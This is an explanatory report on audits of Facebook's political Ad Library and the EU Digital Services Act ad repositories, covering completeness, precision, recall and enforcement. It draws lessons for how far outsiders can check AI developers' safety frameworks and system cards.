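# What audits of political ad archives and platform transparency reports show about AI developers' safety disclosures

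## How ad archives, transparency reports and AI safety disclosures work

An ad archive is a public, searchable record of the ads an online platform has shown. Facebook, Google and Twitter each opened one for political ads in the United States in 2018. Large platforms also publish periodic transparency reports with totals for their content moderation, the removal or restriction of posts that break their rules. In recent years, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to publish similar documents about their models' dangers and the precautions they take.

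In ad archives, transparency reports and AI safety disclosures, a company describes itself, and it usually knows far more about the facts than its readers do. Outsiders have been checking platforms' disclosures since 2018, at first when disclosure was voluntary and later when the law required it. Those checks help show what readers can infer from a company's account of itself. AI disclosure is newer, and outsiders have had fewer ways to check it.

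### Why platforms opened ad archives

Anyone with a television can watch a campaign's commercials, but an ad on a social network reaches only the users the advertiser targets. *Platform ad archives* (Leerssen, Ausloos and colleagues, 2019) traces the demand for archives to this difference. A politician could promise one thing to one group of voters and the opposite to another without rivals or reporters knowing.

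In September 2017, after the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook disclosed that nearly 500 accounts, probably Russian, had bought about $100,000 worth of ads between June 2015 and May 2017, as Abramson (2017) reported in *Time*. The buyer was the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as American activists. House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Exposing Russia’s Effort to Sow Discord Online* counts 3,393 ads, later 3,519, and more than 11.4 million American users exposed to them. The agency's pages also carried 80,000 ordinary posts, which reached more than 126 million Americans. These posts were unpaid, so an ad archive would not have recorded them.

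On 19 October 2017 three US senators proposed the Honest Ads Act. According to *The Honest Ads Act*, a summary by Senator Mark Warner's office, the bill would have required any platform with at least 50 million monthly visitors to keep a public file on every buyer who spent more than $500 in total on election ads. The file would have included a copy of each ad, a description of the audience it targeted, the number of views, the dates and times, the rates charged and the buyer's contact details. The bill had a subcommittee hearing in June 2018 but went no further, according to LegiScan's legislation tracker entry, *Honest Ads Act* (2017). Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2019, but Congress has never passed it.

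Within days of the bill's introduction, Facebook's vice-president for ads, Goldman (2017), promised in *Update on Our Advertising Transparency and Authenticity Efforts* a searchable archive of ads about federal elections, with the amount spent, the number of views and the make-up of the audience. Leerssen and colleagues read the voluntary archives as an attempt to stave off binding regulation, since a platform has no immediate commercial reason to expose its advertisers. The timing is consistent with that reading but doesn't prove the motive. Facebook publicly supported the bill, while some reporters wrote that it was lobbying against it.

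Facebook wrote the specification for its own archive, and the result differed from the Honest Ads Act. Under the bill, the public would have learned whom an advertiser was trying to reach. Facebook's archive instead gave the age, gender and location of the people who had seen the ad. When a reporter asked about this at the launch, in Facebook's *Q&A on Transparency for Electoral and Issue Ads* (2018), the product director answered that the real audience was a better guide to an ad's impact than the advertiser's intent. That view is defensible, but the archive still left out the targeting choices that had originally alarmed people.

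### How an ad enters Facebook's archive

Facebook (Meta since 2021) opened the archive, now called the Ad Library, on 24 May 2018. From the start it covered "issue ads" as well as ads about candidates and elections, because many of the Russian ads had stirred up social divisions without mentioning a candidate. Facebook began with a list of 20 issues. It counted an ad with an opinion on student loan policy as political, but not an ad recruiting students for a university. Google at first included only ads that featured a federal candidate or officeholder. That rule is easier to apply, but it would have missed much of what the Russians bought.

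For an ad that falls within the policy, the route into the archive has five steps:

1. The advertiser verifies its identity and location. Edelson, Dey and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of United States Online Political Advertising Transparency*, went through this themselves. They uploaded a US identity card, had approval about five minutes later and could post ads at once. Facebook also mailed a card to the advertiser's address, which the advertiser had 30 days to answer.
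2. The advertiser declares the ad political by selecting a special category when it creates the ad.
3. The advertiser names the payer, and the name appears on the ad after the words "Paid for by".
4. Facebook reviews the ads that no advertiser has declared. Software does most of this and people do some of it. Users can also report an ad that they think is political.
5. Facebook stores the political ad for seven years, with the payer's name, the audience breakdown, and ranges for the money spent and the views.

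Facebook chose to keep ads in its archive for seven years to cover a US senator's six-year term (Fortune, 2018). According to a note later added to the launch announcement, *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content* (Leathern, 2018), the oldest ads began to leave the archive on 24 May 2025. On that schedule, all the ads from the 2018 midterm elections would have left by the end of 2025.

*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) explains that the treatment of an undeclared political ad depends on when Facebook detects it. If Facebook catches the ad in its first review, the ad never runs and the public never learns of the attempt. If Facebook catches it while it is running, the company stops the ad and archives it with a notice that it ran without a disclaimer, but the payer is never identified. If Facebook never catches it, the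 ad runs as an ordinary commercial ad. Under the rule in force at the time of the audits, ordinary ads disappeared from public view as soon as they became inactive, so the system's worst failures left no public record.

Facebook's archive relies on self-reporting twice, because the advertiser tells Facebook that the ad is political and who paid for it, and Facebook then tells the public. Even a scrupulous platform can publish a false archive if its advertisers lie, which was easy in 2018. Facebook's *Making Advertising Transparent* (2018) required advertisers to give the payer's name accurately, but the company did not check it. A reporter from Vice got Facebook's permission to run ads in the names of sitting US senators. The news organisation ProPublica found 12 campaigns that named non-existent non-profits as payers but had trade associations behind them. Some checking was possible, since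 Google asked for a federal election number or a tax number and vetted it. By 2019 Facebook had begun to demand proof of the buyer's identity in several countries, but advertisers could still use front organisations.

Step 4 has a different weakness, because Facebook itself makes the judgement. At the launch, its staff told reporters that they would miss some political ads and wrongly label others. They did not say how many, so outside auditors had to produce an estimate.

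### What a transparency report counts

An ad archive holds individual items that anyone can look up. A transparency report holds totals. The best-known example is Meta's Community Standards Enforcement Report, which covers posts, comments and accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Rosen (2019), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition*, introduces its five measures:

- prevalence, an estimate of how often users view content that breaks the rules;
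- content actioned, the number of items that Meta took action on;
- proactive rate, the share of those items that Meta found before any user reported them;
- appealed content, the number of items whose removal or restriction users contested;
- restored content, the number of items that Meta put back.

The proactive rate is a percentage of the posts Meta acted on, not of all rule-breaking posts. If Meta acts on 100 posts and found 95 of them before a user complained, the rate is 95%, whether five or five million rule-breaking posts remain on the site. Of the five metrics, only prevalence includes what Meta missed, and Meta estimates it using its own definitions.

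In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, Meta estimates its "enforcement precision" at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. This means that roughly one in eleven enforcement actions on Facebook was a mistake. The disclosure is useful, and a company intent on looking good might not have volunteered it. But outsiders cannot recalculate the figures, because the report does not include the posts. In *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models*, Bernard (2024) notes that third parties can rarely verify such reports. He expects the same of AI developers' reports unless the law provides for audits or independent access.

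### The documents AI developers publish

AI developers disclose safety information in four main kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at set thresholds. For example, the developer might commit not to release a model without stronger safeguards if the model's ability to help build biological weapons exceeds a set level. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A periodic risk report presents the developer's argument and evidence about how much risk its models pose. An incident report describes something that has gone wrong, such as the theft of a model, for a regulator or the public.

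Much of AI developers' safety disclosure began as promises to governments. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made pledges at the White House, according to *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) in AGORA, a public collection of AI policy texts. Eight more companies had joined by that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

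The sixth pledge in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is the closest to a system card. The companies promised to publish a report for every significant new model release, covering the safety tests they had run, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The pledge covers only models more powerful overall than anything already released, so a company that launches a model slightly weaker than its rival's best doesn't have to publish a report. Companies also have to publish tests of dangerous capabilities only to the extent that it is responsible to do so. Details of a weapons test could help someone build the weapon, but the pledge names nobody other than the company to decide when this exception applies.

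At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company was to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and say what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to disclose how they carried this out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists four later signatories and twelve companies with a published framework. Some of the same duties are now law.

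Much as Facebook decided which ads counted as political, AI developers decided which models counted as significant. An important difference is that a risk report is an argument, while an ad archive is a collection of records that a reader can check against the ads themselves. To check an argument, the reader also has to judge the reasoning and consider what evidence the developer may have left out.

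### Completeness, accuracy and enforceability

A disclosure can fail in several ways, including by being incomplete or inaccurate. Completeness is the share of the items a company should have disclosed that it actually did. Accuracy is whether the disclosed items are true and in the right category. An archive that contained every political ad but named the wrong payer for half of them would be complete but badly inaccurate.

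Enforceability is whether anyone can detect, prove and penalise a failure to disclose. It depends a good deal on how the promise is worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' frameworks, found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether the companies had kept them. Such promises are hard to break, so readers can learn very little from the fact that a company has kept them.

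To test whether a disclosure is complete or accurate, an outsider needs ground truth, meaning evidence that is independent of the company making the disclosure. Some exists for political ads. ProPublica, for example, recruited volunteers to share the ads Facebook showed them, and looked for political ads that the company had failed to identify. For a system card, an outside laboratory can sometimes repeat a test on the released model, but only if it knows the test exists.

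Two further measures, precision and recall, describe how well a platform identifies political ads. Suppose a platform reviews 1,000 ads that no advertiser has declared political, and 100 of them are political. The platform flags 80 ads. Of these, 60 are political and 20 are false positives, ads wrongly put in the record. The 40 political ads it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged ads that are political, 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of political ads that the platform flagged, 60 out of 100, or 60%.

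If advertisers had also declared another 900 political ads, the archive would hold 960 of the 1,000 political ads on the platform, and the company could truthfully call it 96% complete. The company's recall on the undeclared ads would still be 60%, which is the figure that matters to someone worried about advertisers who deliberately avoid disclosure.

Precision is easier to check than recall. Anyone can test the platform's precision by reading the 80 flagged ads in the archive. Testing recall requires reading the other 920, which were no longer visible on Facebook once they stopped running. Since March 2019, however, the Ad Library had also displayed commercial ads while they were active, so an auditor could find out what Facebook was missing by copying those ads before they disappeared.

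## Two audits of Facebook's political Ad Library, 2018 to 2021

The first large audit of the Ad Library covered only ads that Facebook had already put there. *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library* (2020), by Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy of New York University, examined the US part of the archive from 24 May 2018, when Facebook began enforcing its rules, to 1 June 2019. The three later joined researchers from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, for a second audit, in which they copied ads from Facebook's website while the ads were still running. This let them count political ads that Facebook had missed, which the first audit could not do.

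### Undeclared ads that Facebook caught late

Facebook gave approved researchers access to the archive through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. At the time, researchers could search the API only by keyword or Facebook page identifier, so nobody could download the whole archive at once. Each week the NYU team took Facebook's published list of pages with political ads, then requested every new ad from each page. The team collected 3.7 million ads from about 122,000 pages, on which advertisers had spent roughly $625 million.

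Edelson and colleagues found 357,099 ads with no payer's name, or 9.7% of the total. A missing name meant that the advertiser had not declared the ad as political and that Facebook had caught it while it was running. Advertisers had spent at least $37 million on these ads.

The result looks much worse when counted by page, since 68,879 pages in the archive (54.6%) had never named a payer for any political ad. But these pages had run only about three political ads each and accounted for 2.4% of the spending. Some may not have been political advertisers, since Facebook also leaves the payer blank when it mistakenly flags an ordinary commercial ad as political.

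The 9.7% consists of ads that Facebook identified only after users had seen them. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Promised To Label Political Ads* (2020) wrongly describes it as the share of election and issue ads that Facebook failed to identify. The ads Facebook never identified weren't in the archive, so the NYU team couldn't count them. Catching more of those ads would have raised the figure and made Facebook look worse. Edelson told BuzzFeed News that the public should be able to find out how good a job Facebook was doing, but couldn't without access to the ads it had not labelled.

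### False names and hidden sponsors

The researchers couldn't tell from outside whether the payers' names, which Facebook rarely checked, were true, but they could check whether the names followed Facebook's rules. Three experts read a random sample of 330 and judged that 77% conformed and another 20% included forbidden but fairly harmless extras, such as a treasurer's name. In the remaining 3%, the advertiser had used an obscure acronym or given no real name, as with "the admins". Typing errors affected more spending than missing names did. On 1,776 pages, advertisers had spelled the payer's name in more than one way, which made it harder to add up $61 million of spending.

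A correctly formatted name can still be false, so the team looked for hidden sponsors by comparing the wording of ads and grouping pages that ran nearly identical ones without declaring a connection. Most of these groups had an innocent explanation. Seventy were political campaigns sharing material, and 35 were non-profits such as AARP, an organisation for older Americans, whose state branches ran the same ads under their own names.

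Sixteen groups looked more like the Russian operation of 2016. Their pages posed as separate communities and posted mostly apolitical material, but at certain times all the pages in a group promoted the same political message. The organisations named as paying for the ads did not appear to exist. One group had 23 pages, including "Our Part Of Ohio", "Gathering Together" for black women and "Union Patriots" for union members. Whoever ran it spent $163,539 on liberal messages, in purchases averaging $23. Per person, the ads appeared about six times as often in Iowa as nationally.

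NYU Tandon School of Engineering's press release *Researchers report widespread disclosure violations in political advertising on Facebook* (2020) puts the sixteen groups' output at 19,526 ads worth at least $3.86 million. It also states that Facebook took an average of 210 days to shut such groups down, but the paper doesn't support that. The 210 days were the average time between a group's first and last ads, and the researchers had no systematic way to tell whether Facebook or the owner had deleted a page.

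The sixteen groups are good evidence that an archive can be useful even when advertisers lie about who paid. The researchers had no truthful payer names, but they could connect the pages because the archive held the text of the ads. They acknowledged that advertisers could evade this method, and rewriting each ad would probably have been enough. They also credited Facebook with publishing far more than its rivals. Twitter, for example, listed only a few hundred advertisers, while Facebook's archive covered 126,000 pages.

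A Facebook spokesman said in *Tens of thousands of political ads on Facebook lacked details of buyer* (Romm and Stanley-Becker, 2020) that the company's measures had "meaningfully changed" since the study. In October 2019, Facebook had begun asking political advertisers for more information about themselves, such as a tax number. But ProPublica later found that many of the payer names on Facebook's political ads still referred to entities that didn't exist.

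### Ads that left the archive

Facebook had promised to keep ads in the archive for seven years, but little more than a year after it opened, the NYU team found that 7,817 of the ads they had downloaded were no longer available. About 2,200 were ads from May 2018 that advertisers had not declared as political, and Facebook had retroactively granted them a grace period. Another 2,200 or so came from news publishers, which Facebook had decided to exempt. The remaining 3,442 were probably ads whose advertisers had disputed the political label.

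One of the researchers read 300 of the removed ads and judged that 79% had never met Facebook's criteria. Much of the removal therefore corrected earlier mistakes. But the sample also included ads from candidates for office, which clearly belonged in the archive.

These removals amounted to only 0.2% of the archive. Facebook had left out far more ads, and when the researchers reported missing ones, it restored 46,210, worth at least $7.4 million, and explained that it had excluded them by accident.

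On 10 December 2019, two days before a British general election, a larger failure made about 40% of the political ads in the UK archive inaccessible. Edelson and colleagues mention this outage, though it happened six months after their study period. According to Fox Business' *Facebook under fire as political ads vanish from archive*, the UK total fell from just under 180,000 ads to fewer than 120,000. A BuzzFeed News article quoted on jmason.ie (2020) puts the loss at about 74,000 ads, which would be about 41%.

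KVIA reported that researchers at Who Targets Me, a non-profit that tracks online ads, noticed that ads they had used in their work no longer came up in searches, and alerted Facebook. The company had not announced the fault. The archive also showed a total of less than £200 for Boris Johnson's election spending, when the real figure was around £100,000. Facebook told City A.M. (*Political adverts disappear from Facebook's online library*) that it had fixed a bug and restored all the UK ads.

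Similar problems had occurred during the European Parliament elections earlier that year. Jason Chuang, a researcher at Mozilla, told BuzzFeed News that the API often returned incomplete data and that some ads disappeared from one day to the next. Outsiders can notice such losses only if they kept an earlier copy or remember the missing data.

### Volunteers' browsers and planted ads

An auditor needs another source to find political ads that never reached the archive. For *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020), Silva, Vaz de Melo and colleagues asked Facebook users in Brazil to install a browser extension that copied the ads in their feeds. More than 2,000 people installed it, and 715 used it actively between March and October 2018, which included the presidential election. The extension did not pick up ads with Facebook's official electoral label, so it collected only ads that nobody had declared.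 The researchers kept only ads in Portuguese from the official campaign period and removed near-duplicates, which left 38,110 ads.

The researchers trained a neural network to recognise political ads and set its threshold high enough that it would wrongly flag only about 1% of non-political ads. It flagged 835 ads, about 2.2% of the total. The researchers read 300 of these and found 19 that were not political and two they were unsure about. In earlier tests at this threshold, the network had missed about a fifth of political ads, so the true number of political ads was probably higher than 835.

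The 2.2% is a share of the undeclared ads that these volunteers saw on their computers, so it does not show what share of Brazil's political ads was missing from the archive. Not all the advertisers were hiding. Ninety of the 835 ads carried a tax number and a label such as "electoral advertising", as Brazilian law required, and their advertisers had apparently overlooked Facebook's separate requirement to declare them.

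In *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) tested whether Facebook and Google wrongly blocked ads. During the 2018 US midterm campaign, their volunteers submitted 477 ads to the two platforms, including ads for government websites and civic events. Facebook wrongly prohibited 4.2% of the ads it received overall and 17.5% of those for government websites. Google wrongly prohibited none. The researchers found no evidence of political bias in Facebook's errors.

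Google may have scored better partly because its rule was narrower, since Facebook was also trying to police issue ads. Matias and colleagues point out that US election regulators had not restricted issue ads, because they are so difficult to define. The researchers placed ads themselves, so they could also observe Facebook's first review, which the archive does not show.

### Copying the ads before they disappeared

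Browser extensions and planted ads yield small samples. Le Pochat and colleagues tried to collect every ad from every page that had recently run a political ad. They couldn't use the API, because it returned only ads that the advertiser or Facebook had already marked as political.

They used the Ad Library's website instead because it also showed active commercial ads. From 9 July 2020 to 9 February 2021, the team's software copied each page's listing about once a day. Fourteen days after first seeing an ad, the software looked it up again to check whether Facebook had since marked it as political. The researchers acknowledged that Facebook's terms may have prohibited automated copying but argued that the public interest justified it.

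The researchers collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages. Advertisers had declared 4.1 million of these as political. The researchers still had to work out which of the remaining ads were political, but there were nearly 30 million, too many to read.

To count the ads Facebook missed, the researchers looked only at pages whose owners were plainly political, such as registered candidates, parties and campaign committees, and pages whose owners described them on Facebook as belonging to a politician or political organisation. Facebook requires these advertisers to declare every ad, whatever it is about, so the researchers could count any undeclared ad as a violation without interpreting its content. They found 116,963 undeclared ads that Facebook had not flagged within 14 days.

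To count mistaken detections, three of the researchers read a random sample of 300 US ads that Facebook had flagged as political after the advertiser failed to declare them. They tried to apply Facebook's definition rather than their own. They judged 65 of the ads political and 166 not political, and could not agree on the other 69. So at least 55.3% of the sampled detections were wrong.

### Precision and recall

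Worldwide, Facebook flagged 72,678 undeclared ads within 14 days. If 55.3% of these flags were mistakes, as in the US sample, 40,191 were wrong and 32,487 were correct.

| | Facebook flagged the ad | Facebook did not flag the ad |
|---|---|---|
| **Political** | 32,487 | 116,963 |
| **Not political** | 40,191 | unknown, but many millions |

The two measures follow from the table:

- Precision = 32,487 ÷ (32,487 + 40,191) = 0.45
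- Recall = 32,487 ÷ (32,487 + 116,963) = 0.22

Taken at face value, these figures mean that most of the undeclared ads Facebook flagged as political were not political, and that it missed almost four in five undeclared political ads.

The precision figure favors Facebook because the researchers subtracted only the ads they all agreed were mistakes, which in effect counted the 69 disputed ads as correct detections. Without the disputed ads, precision is 65 out of 231, or 28%. If all 69 were mistakes, precision is 65 out of 300, or 22%, and recall drops to about 12%. Some of the disputed ads may have no right answer, because the researchers disagreed mainly where Facebook's definition was ambiguous.

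The recall figure is rougher still, because it combines counts from different groups of advertisers. The 32,487 correct detections are an estimate for all pages, based on an American error rate, while the 116,963 missed ads come only from clearly political pages. The misses therefore exclude undeclared issue ads run by charities or companies, so Le Pochat and colleagues believe Facebook's real performance was worse than their estimate.

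However, the audit may understate Facebook's recall for the process as a whole, because it leaves out any political ads that Facebook stopped at the first review. Facebook reported that in the months before the 2020 US election it rejected about 3.3 million submissions from advertisers who had not completed its authorisation process. Outsiders can't tell how many of those were political, or how often the same advertiser tried again.

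### Why the same data gave 4.5%, 4.9% and 83%

The clearly political pages ran 2.59 million ads. Of these, 4.5% were political ads that neither the advertiser nor Facebook had marked, so the archive was about 95% complete for these pages. Advertisers had declared nearly all of the archived ads themselves. Facebook caught 6,010 (4.9%) of the 122,973 ads they failed to declare.

When the findings came out in December 2021, a spokesperson for Meta (formerly Facebook) said that "the vast majority" of the political ads were properly labelled and that fewer than 5% had potential issues (Michigan Public, *Researchers explain why they believe Facebook mishandles political ads*, 2021). The spokesperson also complained that the researchers had not mentioned that Facebook offered more transparency than television, radio or any other digital platform.

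The NYU group's own summary, Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*, gave a very different number, reporting that Facebook had made the wrong decision on 83% of the undeclared ads that either Facebook or the researchers considered political. This figure is the sum of the 40,191 mistaken detections and the 116,963 misses, divided by the table's total of about 189,600 ads. It excludes some 29.5 million ads that neither Facebook nor the researchers had identified as political. If we include those ads and assume Facebook was right about them, the error rate falls to about 0.5%.

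These percentages are all arithmetically correct. Meta's figure is the relevant one for a historian who wants to know whether the archive is a reasonable record of what parties and candidates advertised. Anyone worried about advertisers who hide, as the Russian buyers did, should look instead at the 4.9%, which is very low.

### The gap between countries

According to Cybersecurity for Democracy, 0.85% of ads from self-described political pages in the United States were neither declared as political by the advertiser nor detected by Facebook. The share was 34% in Argentina, 37% in North Macedonia and 45% in Malaysia.

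Edelson suggested to Michigan Public that Facebook was relying on lists of keywords. Compiling such a list takes knowledge of a country's politics, which she thought Facebook had not invested in acquiring outside the United States. This could explain both the false alarms in the United States and the misses elsewhere, but it is an inference about software she could not inspect. In the paper, the researchers attribute only six of the mistaken US detections to a likely keyword mix-up, such as a shop called "Mayors". They also warn that election timing and the importance of particular pages could explain some of the differences between countries.

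The underlying counts suggest another reason the American archive was more complete: fewer undeclared ads were running in the first place. US political pages failed to declare 11,356 ads, and Facebook caught 416 of them, or 3.7%, slightly below the worldwide rate of 4.9%. So once an undeclared ad was running, Facebook was no better at catching it in the United States than elsewhere. The data don't show whether fewer were running because American advertisers were more diligent or because Facebook's first review was stricter there.

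### Errors that came from vague rules

Of the 166 US ads that Facebook had wrongly flagged, 73 were for ordinary products or services. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes one from a Las Vegas Ford dealer inviting people to look at its new cars. The researchers saw no obvious reason for many of these decisions.

Other mistakes are easier to understand. Twenty-four of the ads concerned COVID-19 and 18 concerned other health matters. Facebook's policy covered ads about social issues that "seek to influence public opinion", so reviewers had to guess the advertiser's purpose. An ad for a vaccination clinic may only tell people where to go, but it can look like advocacy during a political argument about vaccines. Le Pochat told Michigan Public that the policy could stop a community group from publicising a vaccine drive.

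The researchers also had difficulty applying the policy. Most of their disagreements were about social issues, but they also had to decide how to treat incidental references, such as a candidate's yard sign visible in a property listing. Three people who had studied the policy could not agree on 23% of the flagged ads, so no software could have classified them all correctly. But the policy's vagueness does little to excuse the 116,963 missed ads, because the rule for parties and candidates was clear. Facebook could have caught those ads by checking what kind of page had placed them.

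Successful appeals understate how often Facebook took ads down by mistake. Facebook reversed 1,413 takedowns, about 1.2% of all the detections the researchers found, including late ones, but their sample suggests that more than half of those detections were mistakes. Many advertisers presumably didn't think a cheap ad was worth appealing over, or appealed and lost.

### Repeat violators and the post-election pause

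When Facebook caught an advertiser running an undeclared political ad, it usually removed the ad and imposed little further penalty. Facebook told the NYU team during the first audit that it enforced its policy ad by ad. The team found no meaningful long-term penalty for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which had repeatedly failed to declare political ads even though Facebook barred foreign entities from buying them.

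The second audit found much the same. Facebook flagged undeclared ads on 13,900 pages, but only 458 of those pages (3.3%) later disappeared from the site, compared with 7.2% of all pages in the study. The researchers then followed the 75 pages with the most flagged ads, all of which kept advertising. After Facebook took down some of their ads, 22 of the pages declared a larger share, but 12 of those improved only briefly. Another 48, mostly news aggregators, declared hardly any of their ads.

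Harsher penalties, such as a suspension after every few detections, would have hit many innocent shops because Facebook was often wrong. More than half of the 13,900 pages had not declared any political ads during the study, so many of their owners may have been unaware of the rules or wrongly accused. Le Pochat and colleagues recommended closer monitoring of obviously political pages, where Facebook was much less likely to make a mistake, along with temporary bans for repeat offenders.

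The researchers could test enforcement after the US election because Facebook banned all political ads in the United States from 4 November 2020 to 4 March 2021. During the part of the ban that the study covered, 1,018 pages that had previously run only declared political ads ran 71,426 undeclared ones. The researchers inferred from the pages' history that these ads were very likely political, though some may not have been. The undeclared ads they found after the election included some from a US senator and former presidential candidate who had spent almost $10 million on Facebook ads, so campaigns that obeyed the ban were at a disadvantage.

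Repeat offenders were still a problem in 2025, when the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, examined the biggest spenders on political ads in Meta's archive for its report *Broken Promises*. It identified 63 advertisers that had used deceptive or fraudulent practices, according to Briefly's *Spam and Scams Proliferate in Facebook's Political Ads*. Meta had previously removed ads from many of them, but more than half had recently posted new ones.

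### Whether enforcement improved

Undeclared ads that Facebook caught late made up 9.7% of political ads in the first audit and 1.7% in the second. The share of pages with at least one such ad fell from 68.3% to 5.2%. Le Pochat and colleagues took this as a sign that more advertisers knew and followed the rules. Edelson told Michigan Public that things had got "somewhat better".

There was probably some progress, but it is hard to tell how much. Late detections also become rarer if Facebook catches fewer ads, and the first audit has no count of missed ads to rule that out. The first audit also covered only the United States, while the second covered 71 countries and counted detections only within 14 days. Including the 49,263 ads that Facebook apparently flagged later raises the second audit's figure from 1.7% to 2.9%. Less than two weeks before the 2020 election, Edelson gave BuzzFeed News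 a figure of 8.6% for US ads that year, which suggests much less progress.

Comparing the audits' rates of mistaken detections is even less reliable. Le Pochat and colleagues compare their 55% with 79% from the first audit, but the 79% came from ads that Facebook had already withdrawn from the archive, a group in which one would expect many mistakes.

The second audit also had gaps. The researchers followed only pages with at least one known political ad, so they excluded advertisers who never declared a political ad and were never caught running an undeclared one. They also missed about a quarter of the political ads that the API later returned. A common cause of gaps was that Facebook's website would not load more than about 7,800 ads for a single page. The researchers also had to assume that the site listed every active ad, because they could not check this independently.

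Le Pochat and colleagues asked Facebook to archive all ads, not just those marked as political, so that others could find political ads it had missed. The EU's Digital Services Act later required the largest platforms to keep such archives.

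## Tests of the ad repositories required by EU law

Article 39 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish a repository of all the ads they show. Nobody therefore has to decide first whether an ad is political, a judgement Facebook had often got wrong. The requirement took effect for the first group of companies in August 2023. Several teams have since tested whether the repositories contain the ads people see and whether researchers can find those ads in them.

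### What Article 39 requires

Hannes Snellman's *Art. 39 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists what a repository must hold for each ad:

- the content, including the product or brand and the subject matter;
- the person or organisation behind the ad, and the payer if that is someone else;
- the dates on which it ran;
- whether the advertiser aimed it at particular groups, and the main criteria for including or excluding people;
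- the number of people it reached, broken down by country for the targeted groups.

The public must be able to search the repository by several criteria at once, and the company must also offer an API. Each ad has to stay in the repository until a year after it last ran. Companies must make "reasonable efforts" to keep the information accurate and complete, but that standard doesn't specify how many missing ads are too many.

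The one-year retention period is much shorter than the seven years Facebook had promised for political ads, and Article 39 doesn't mention spending. It does require the targeting criteria that Facebook had left out. If a platform has taken down an ad as illegal or against its rules, the repository must omit the content, the advertiser and the payer, and give details of the removal instead. This keeps illegal material out of a public archive, but it also hides the ads that someone studying fraud would most want to read.

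*Advertising Transparency Under the EU Digital Services Act* (Prescott, 2026) describes failed requests by Amazon and the owners of two pornography sites, Pornhub and XVideos, for interim relief from the duty to provide an ad repository. Amazon argued that a repository would expose business secrets. The owner of XVideos argued that its advertisers would leave for smaller sites, which have no such duty. The EU's top court found too little evidence of irreparable harm. It also didn't think a move to smaller sites would undermine the law, since the largest platforms pose particular risks.

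ChatGPT will soon need a repository too. The European Commission designated it a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and it must meet the ad transparency duties by the end of December, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026).

### What changed under the law

In 2019 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the ad archive APIs that Facebook and Google had just opened voluntarily. Neither gave targeting criteria or figures on how users responded to ads. Facebook and Google had both added this information by the time Mozilla and the research company CheckFirst tested the repositories of 11 companies between December 2023 and January 2024. Mozilla's *Full Disclosure* (2024) says the DSA turned many of Mozilla's earlier requests into law, but concludes that none of the 11 companies had a fully functional repository.

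Some of these improvements might have come without a law, so a comparison between countries is better evidence. NetLab UFRJ, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, made one in 2025. Meta's API covered every ad that users had seen in the EU, but only ads about politics and social issues in Brazil. TikTok's repository left out all Brazilian ads. Both companies had the necessary software, so the difference is hard to explain except by the law. The United Kingdom had no equivalent law, but Meta and TikTok had extended much of their EU systems there, which NetLab UFRJ attributes to spillover from the EU rules.

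### Checking the archive against users' feeds

The audits of Facebook's political ads had to start from Facebook's own list of pages or its own website. In a feed-to-archive check, the auditor instead records the ads that people see on their screens, waits until the repository should contain them, and then looks up each one. The share found is an estimate of the repository's completeness that doesn't depend on the company's account of which ads it showed.

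Mozilla and CheckFirst captured 100 ads on each service and searched for them by keyword or advertiser 24 hours later. They left out Amazon, which was temporarily exempt.

| Service | Ads found, out of 100 | A problem with the repository or API |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 100 | No keyword search |
| LinkedIn | 100 | No filtering or sorting |
| Snapchat | 100 | Search only by the advertiser's exact name |
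| X | 100 | Only a file to download, which took 5 to 10 minutes to load |
| AliExpress | 99 | Targeting data absent or incomplete for 65% of the ads |
| Pinterest | 87 | No working API found |
| Instagram | 83 | Some API fields occasionally missing |
| TikTok | 83 | Image field in the API often empty |
| Bing | about 75 | No searches with accented letters |
| Google Search | 67 | No keyword search |
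| Facebook | 65 | No beneficiary named on 13% of the ads |

On Apple's App Store, Booking.com and Zalando, the researchers couldn't reliably match the ads they had seen to particular entries, partly because many entries looked alike.

X and AliExpress did nearly perfectly on this test, but Mozilla calls them the worst examples overall. To get X's file, a user had to name the advertiser, country and dates, and the file contained a link to each ad instead of its content. AliExpress required an account and blocked the researchers for scrolling too fast. Meta had one of the better search tools, but the researchers couldn't find about a third of the Facebook ads with it. Completeness and ease of use therefore need separate tests, because a good result on one is a poor guide to the other.

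The percentages are also rough. With 100 ads, chance could move Facebook's figure by about nine points in either direction, and a perfect score is compatible with about 3% of ads being missing. A failed search doesn't prove that an ad is absent. Google assembles many search ads from interchangeable pieces of text, so the repository may hold a different version from the one the user saw. Some Google ads also took 48 to 72 hours to appear, which would explain a failed search after 24 hours, though Article 39 requires an entry for the whole time an ad is running.

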